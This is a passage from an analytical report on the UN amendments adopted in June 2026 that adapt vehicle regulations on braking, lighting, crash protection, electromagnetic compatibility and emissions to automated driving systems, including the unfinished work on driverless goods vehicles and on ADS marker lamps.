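A brake warning lamp is useful because the driver responds by slowing down, stopping or taking the car to a garage, and an ADS that receives the warning has to respond in some equivalent way. The braking drafts deal with how the warning reaches the ADS, so the response presumably depends on the ADS regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another amendment, which appears to be the one on vehicles fuelled by liquefied petroleum gas, covers both the fault signal to the ADS and the activation of a limp-home mode, in which a vehicle can continue with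 reduced performance.

Manual control of the brakes is also harder to give up than a warning lamp, because the driver's foot is the fallback if the assistance fails. The EU's 2022 rules had not fully solved this problem. The requirement can be relaxed safely only if the braking system has an equally independent fallback.

No. 48, the lighting regulation, specifies which lamps a vehicle has and how they work. Many of those lamps are there for other road users. An ADS may be able to detect a cyclist in the dark without headlamps, but the cyclist still needs to see the vehicle. The drafters therefore had to keep the lamps and adapt how they operate.

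The text of the newest version of No. 48, with corrections from May 2026, adds general provisions and special requirements for vehicles with an ADS. It also changes the rules for many individual lamps to account for ADS operation. A vehicle's load affects the angle of its headlamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revised test conditions modify the loading for automated vehicles and define a "seating position 1". This gives testers a reference seat even if the vehicle has no driver's seat.

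The same text introduces signals that project chevrons onto the road to show which way a vehicle is turning. These signals aren't specific to driverless vehicles, and the lighting experts had been working on them separately. The ADS changes to No. 48 are in two supplements, one for the 08 series and one for the 09 series, whereas the drafters amended only the newest series of each braking regulation. A manufacturer with a lighting design approved under the 08 series may therefore have less to redo when it adds an ADS. The separate proposal for lamps that show when an ADS is driving remained unresolved.

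### Seat belts and crash tests

Crash protection rules have to change for vehicles without a driver's seat, but the people inside still need protection. Regulation No. 12 originally protected the driver from the steering mechanism in a collision. The amendment extends it to category X, replaces "driver" with "occupant" and divides the scope into two parts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first covers protection against the steering mechanism and electric shock in a frontal collision. The second covers steering controls and how well they protect occupants in an impact.

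This is more careful than exempting every vehicle without a steering wheel from the whole of No. 12, which would have removed the protection against electric shock along with the protection against steering column injuries. Such a vehicle has no steering column to injure anyone, but if it is an electric shuttle, it can still give its passengers a shock after a crash.

GRSP, the working party for crash protection, adopted the amendment to No. 12 in December 2025, together with those on seat belts (No. 16), frontal collisions (No. 94) and side collisions (No. 95). GRSP's standard wording extends a regulation to category X, but applies the requirements for ADS vehicles to a dual-mode car only while an ADS feature is active. Someone driving such a car therefore has the same protection as in any other car.

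This formula is easy to apply to a warning lamp, because the car can change the signal when it changes mode. A dual-mode car's body stays the same, so its structure has to meet the requirements for both modes, and its belts have to protect people however they are allowed to sit while the ADS drives. If a manufacturer let the person at the wheel turn the seat round, a test with a forward-facing dummy would not show how well the belt works in that position. The formula also depends on the ADS requirements it refers to being adequate, and the crash requirements for category Y, whose vehicles carry nobody but can still hit people, were still unfinished in June 2026.

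GRSP had little time to check such details. WP.29 had confirmed in November 2025 that it wanted all the ADS amendments ready for June, so GRSP had to adopt its proposals at the December session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its task force was still revising them alongside that meeting. In May 2026 the task force prepared corrections to all four regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Passive Safety* (2026) reports that GRSP adopted further amendments to No. 95 at its session of 1 to 5 June. That session ended less than three weeks before WP.29 met to vote.

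## What was adopted in June 2026, and what remains unfinished?

GRSP had so little time because WP.29 had decided to keep its June 2026 deadline. In November 2025, France's representative, speaking for the chairs of the expert groups, warned that some amendments might be late, according to GlobalAutoRegs. He or she gave WP.29 two options, which were to keep the June 2026 deadline for the whole package or, apparently, to leave part of it until November. After a long discussion, WP.29 chose June. The European Commission's representative wanted the work finished by then even if individual countries had to bypass the working parties and send proposals directly to WP.29.

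Splitting the package would have caused a delay of about five months, and the new rules on how an ADS must perform, which were due in June, are of little use without the amendments. But that delay would have been short for a review that had already lasted more than three years, and the drafters could have used the time to check their texts.

GRSP met less than three weeks later and adopted 18 proposals in four days, on subjects ranging from door latches to hydrogen vehicles. In April 2026 its task force found minor mistakes in three proposals, including those on interior fittings and frontal collisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some other working parties had not finished by March, when France's representative warned WP.29 that small discrepancies might remain between their texts. WP.29 agreed to take corrections in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*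 (2026). The haste seems to have caused mostly editorial errors, although authorities may find others once they start applying the texts.

### How many amendments WP.29 adopted

In June, the committee that votes under the 1958 Agreement adopted 92 proposals, which covered 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. France's report in March had listed 93, so the drafters presumably dropped or merged one. There are more proposals than regulations because some regulations, such as the one on lighting, needed more than one amendment. UN News reported "roughly 90," which is consistent with both the March and June totals.

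A status report of 17 November 2026 gives a higher total of 120 amendments, one correction and three new regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This total appears to cover everything adopted in June, in which case about 28 of the amendments would be unrelated to the review. The European Commission described one of these, which stops bicycle tyres from being certified as moped tyres. The package had four proposals for the heavy-vehicle braking regulation, but only the one for its newest series adapts it to automated driving.

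### When the changes take effect

UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month. But François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, expected them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The UN Regulations should enter into force in January 2027. The November status report gives 28 January as the possible date for UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, and most of the amendments. The UN Secretary-General received the draft of No. 185 on 28 July and notified governments on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). To block it, more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, must object within six months. This is very unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour.

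The parties to the 1998 Agreement established the global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving at the June session, with no six-month wait. But it affects manufacturers only once a country has put it into national law. The one-month estimate therefore doesn't match the procedure under either treaty. It may refer to the notification, which went out about five weeks after the vote.

### What approval does not settle

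Type approval certifies how a vehicle is built. National law still decides whether it may drive itself on public roads, who is liable after a crash, and whether a company may run a driverless taxi service. A shuttle with every UN approval could therefore be legal to sell in a country but not allowed to carry passengers there.

Countries can also decline to apply a new UN Regulation, so No. 185 will not bind a country that gives notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it on the starting date. Such a country could recognise a driverless car's brakes under the amended braking regulation without having to recognise the car's driving system.

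China voted for the GTR under the 1998 Agreement, and its industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards based on it. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standards will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. They will also strengthen requirements for user training. A car that meets the GTR may therefore still need changes before its maker can sell it in China.

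The United States also voted for the GTR but is outside the 1958 Agreement, so the 92 amendments do not change its vehicle standards. In June 2026, its Department of Transportation proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In October, its road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed further equipment rules for such vehicles (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). The government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*).

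### Which groups closed

The chairs planned to disband the task forces in GRVA, GRSG, GRPE and GRBP after June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But GRPE's group continued until October to deal with an emissions regulation. The two remaining groups are GRSP's, which is writing crash rules for category Y, and GRE's, which is working on lamps that show when an ADS is driving.

The closures include FADS, the coordinator, which leaves the remaining subjects to separate working parties. France left open the possibility of further joint work.

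### Crash rules for category Y

Many crash tests measure injuries to dummies in the seats, but a category Y vehicle has no seats. In a crash, it can still leak fuel, give a rescuer an electric shock or do too much damage to a smaller car. In mid-2025 the experts decided to put the relevant requirements into a new regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R127*.

The task force submitted a draft to GRSP in June 2026. It had removed references to the R-point, the passenger compartment and the roof pillars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRSP-TF-AVRS draft status report to GRSP* (2026). The draft covers only goods vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes (category N1), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of work on a new UN Regulation* (2026), so it excludes heavy driverless trucks without a cab.

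The crash tests come from existing regulations. In the August version, the manufacturer chooses one of two frontal tests in agreement with the technical service. The side test leaves out the pole impact, and the rear test is unchanged, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Y-category crash protection* (2026). These vehicles have no occupants for a pole test to protect, but the test may still be useful for an electric delivery pod, because a pole can push deep into the side of a vehicle and damage the battery.

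The September draft limits continuous fuel leakage after a crash to 30 grams per minute and hydrogen leakage to 118 litres per minute, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also sets two criteria to limit harm to whatever the vehicle hits, but the drafters had not settled the values. The first limit would be between 40 and 45 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The second would be between 100 and 120 "gt", which appears to be deceleration multiplied by mass in tonnes. If so, a 2-tonne pod decelerating at 40 g would reach 80 gt and pass, while a 3-tonne pod would reach 120 gt and pass only if the limit were set at 120. The second limit would therefore give makers of heavier vehicles more reason to soften the front.

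Pedestrian protection will come through an amendment to the existing Regulation No. 127. It uses the R-point to decide which vehicles are exempt, so the task force plans to use the shape of the vehicle's front instead. In September the task force accepted a proposal from OICA, the carmakers' association, and the next step is to collect vehicle measurements. The drafters also need new boundaries for the test areas, because a pod may have no windscreen.

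GRSP is due to discuss amendments for automated vehicles again at its session of 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposals GRSP adopted in December 2025 went to a vote in June 2026 and should take effect in January 2027. If the category Y rules follow the same timetable, they will not apply before early 2028.

### Lamps that show when an ADS is driving

ADS marker lamps would show other road users that the system is driving. In October 2025, Japan wanted the lighting experts to have a regulation ready by mid-2026, alongside the ADS regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025). The chair and the experts from France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA wanted the lamps to be visible from all sides, so that pedestrians as well as the police could see them.

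GRE did not discuss a first full draft until autumn 2026. Japan again asked for quick completion, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the turquoise colour, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They suggested consulting WP.1, the UN body on road traffic rules. GRE's chair asked for an official document for the next session.

A colour is useful only if people recognise it, so there is good reason to use the same one everywhere. The American proposal for cyan lights supports choosing turquoise, because both are blue-green. But the Commission and the Netherlands made a reasonable point about WP.1, since the lamps would be a new traffic signal as well as vehicle equipment.

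Technical questions also remain. In September the task force discussed whether the new lamps could replace front position lamps and daytime running lights, and at what angles side lamps must be visible, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026). The task force's working draft sets requirements for any new lamps a manufacturer fits, including separate brightness levels for day and night, but does not stop countries from prohibiting their use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026).

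Under the task force chair's proposals, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. A car driving itself across a border may therefore have to switch them on or off. Pedestrians in different countries would also learn to interpret the lamps differently, because an unlit lamp could mean either that a person is driving or that the country bans the signal.

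### Electromagnetic compatibility

UN Regulation No. 10 requires tests of whether a vehicle's electronics keep working near sources of radio interference. This matters more with an ADS because interference with a sensor could affect the driving when nobody is there to correct it.

The June amendment requires the automated driving system to be running during the test. If the system cannot work in the laboratory, the manufacturer may use another method with the approval authority's agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This exception may be important because the vehicle normally stands still in the laboratory and its sensors detect no road. It also gives each authority considerable discretion, and other countries have to recognise the result.

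A later paper raises the questions of whether tests on a stationary vehicle are enough for systems that take over driving tasks, and whether such systems need a dedicated test mode. It also notes that the new ADS rules and the lane-keeping regulation are worded differently on this subject. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper proposes that a small drafting group from GRE and GRVA write one requirement for automated driving and driver assistance. GRE has extended the mandate of its group on electromagnetic compatibility until December 2028.

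### Light four-wheelers, shuttles and delivery robots

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheelers (categories L6 and L7), according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). But the working parties have not finished reviewing the other regulations that apply to light four-wheelers, and some of those may still be written for vehicles with a driver.

IMMA, the motorcycle makers' association, told WP.29 in March 2026 that its members do not make automated vehicles in these categories and that it saw no urgency. It would not lead the work but wanted to be consulted. IMMA's position is weak evidence about demand from other companies. The small quadricycle makers may need the changes most, but they had no representative in the 2024 talks on categories and may be the least able to ask for them.

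The expert groups also concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need further vehicle categories, depending on what governments and industry ask for. Categories X and Y do not distinguish a slow delivery robot from a driverless van that travels at ordinary road speeds.

Any such request may have to compete with other work. A new group on priorities prepared draft terms of reference for WP.29's November 2026 session, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations' *Session Program* (2026) lists for 17 to 20 November. The group would develop criteria such as urgency, safety benefits and the number of interested parties, with recommendations due by November 2028. Light four-wheelers could rank low on the number of interested parties.

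### Global technical regulations and emissions

The review has changed the older GTRs much less than the UN Regulations. Apart from the new GTR on automated driving, the Commission's list for June 2026 contained changes to only two GTRs, on pedestrian safety and hydrogen vehicles, and neither was about automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, FADS in GRVA found that GTR No. 3 (motorcycle brakes) and GTR No. 8 (electronic stability control) either needed no amendment or had no government to sponsor one.

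GTR No. 15, on emissions tests for cars and vans, may also change in 2027. OICA told GRPE's task force in October 2026 that it intended to propose an update for the April session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The June package contained an amendment to the 04 series of the corresponding UN Regulation, No. 154, allowing approval of vehicles with an ADS, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R154* (2026) shows. Amendments to the 02 and 03 series were still outstanding when the task force agreed to close.

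The task force also left the ADS's energy consumption for GRPE to address separately. The sensors and computers need power whenever the system is driving, which could noticeably shorten an electric car's range. A laboratory test with the ADS switched off would not measure this extra consumption.

GRVA's group on automated driving has begun a second phase, with its first session planned for The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group has asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to No. 185 and the matching GTR, with final drafts due by January 2029.
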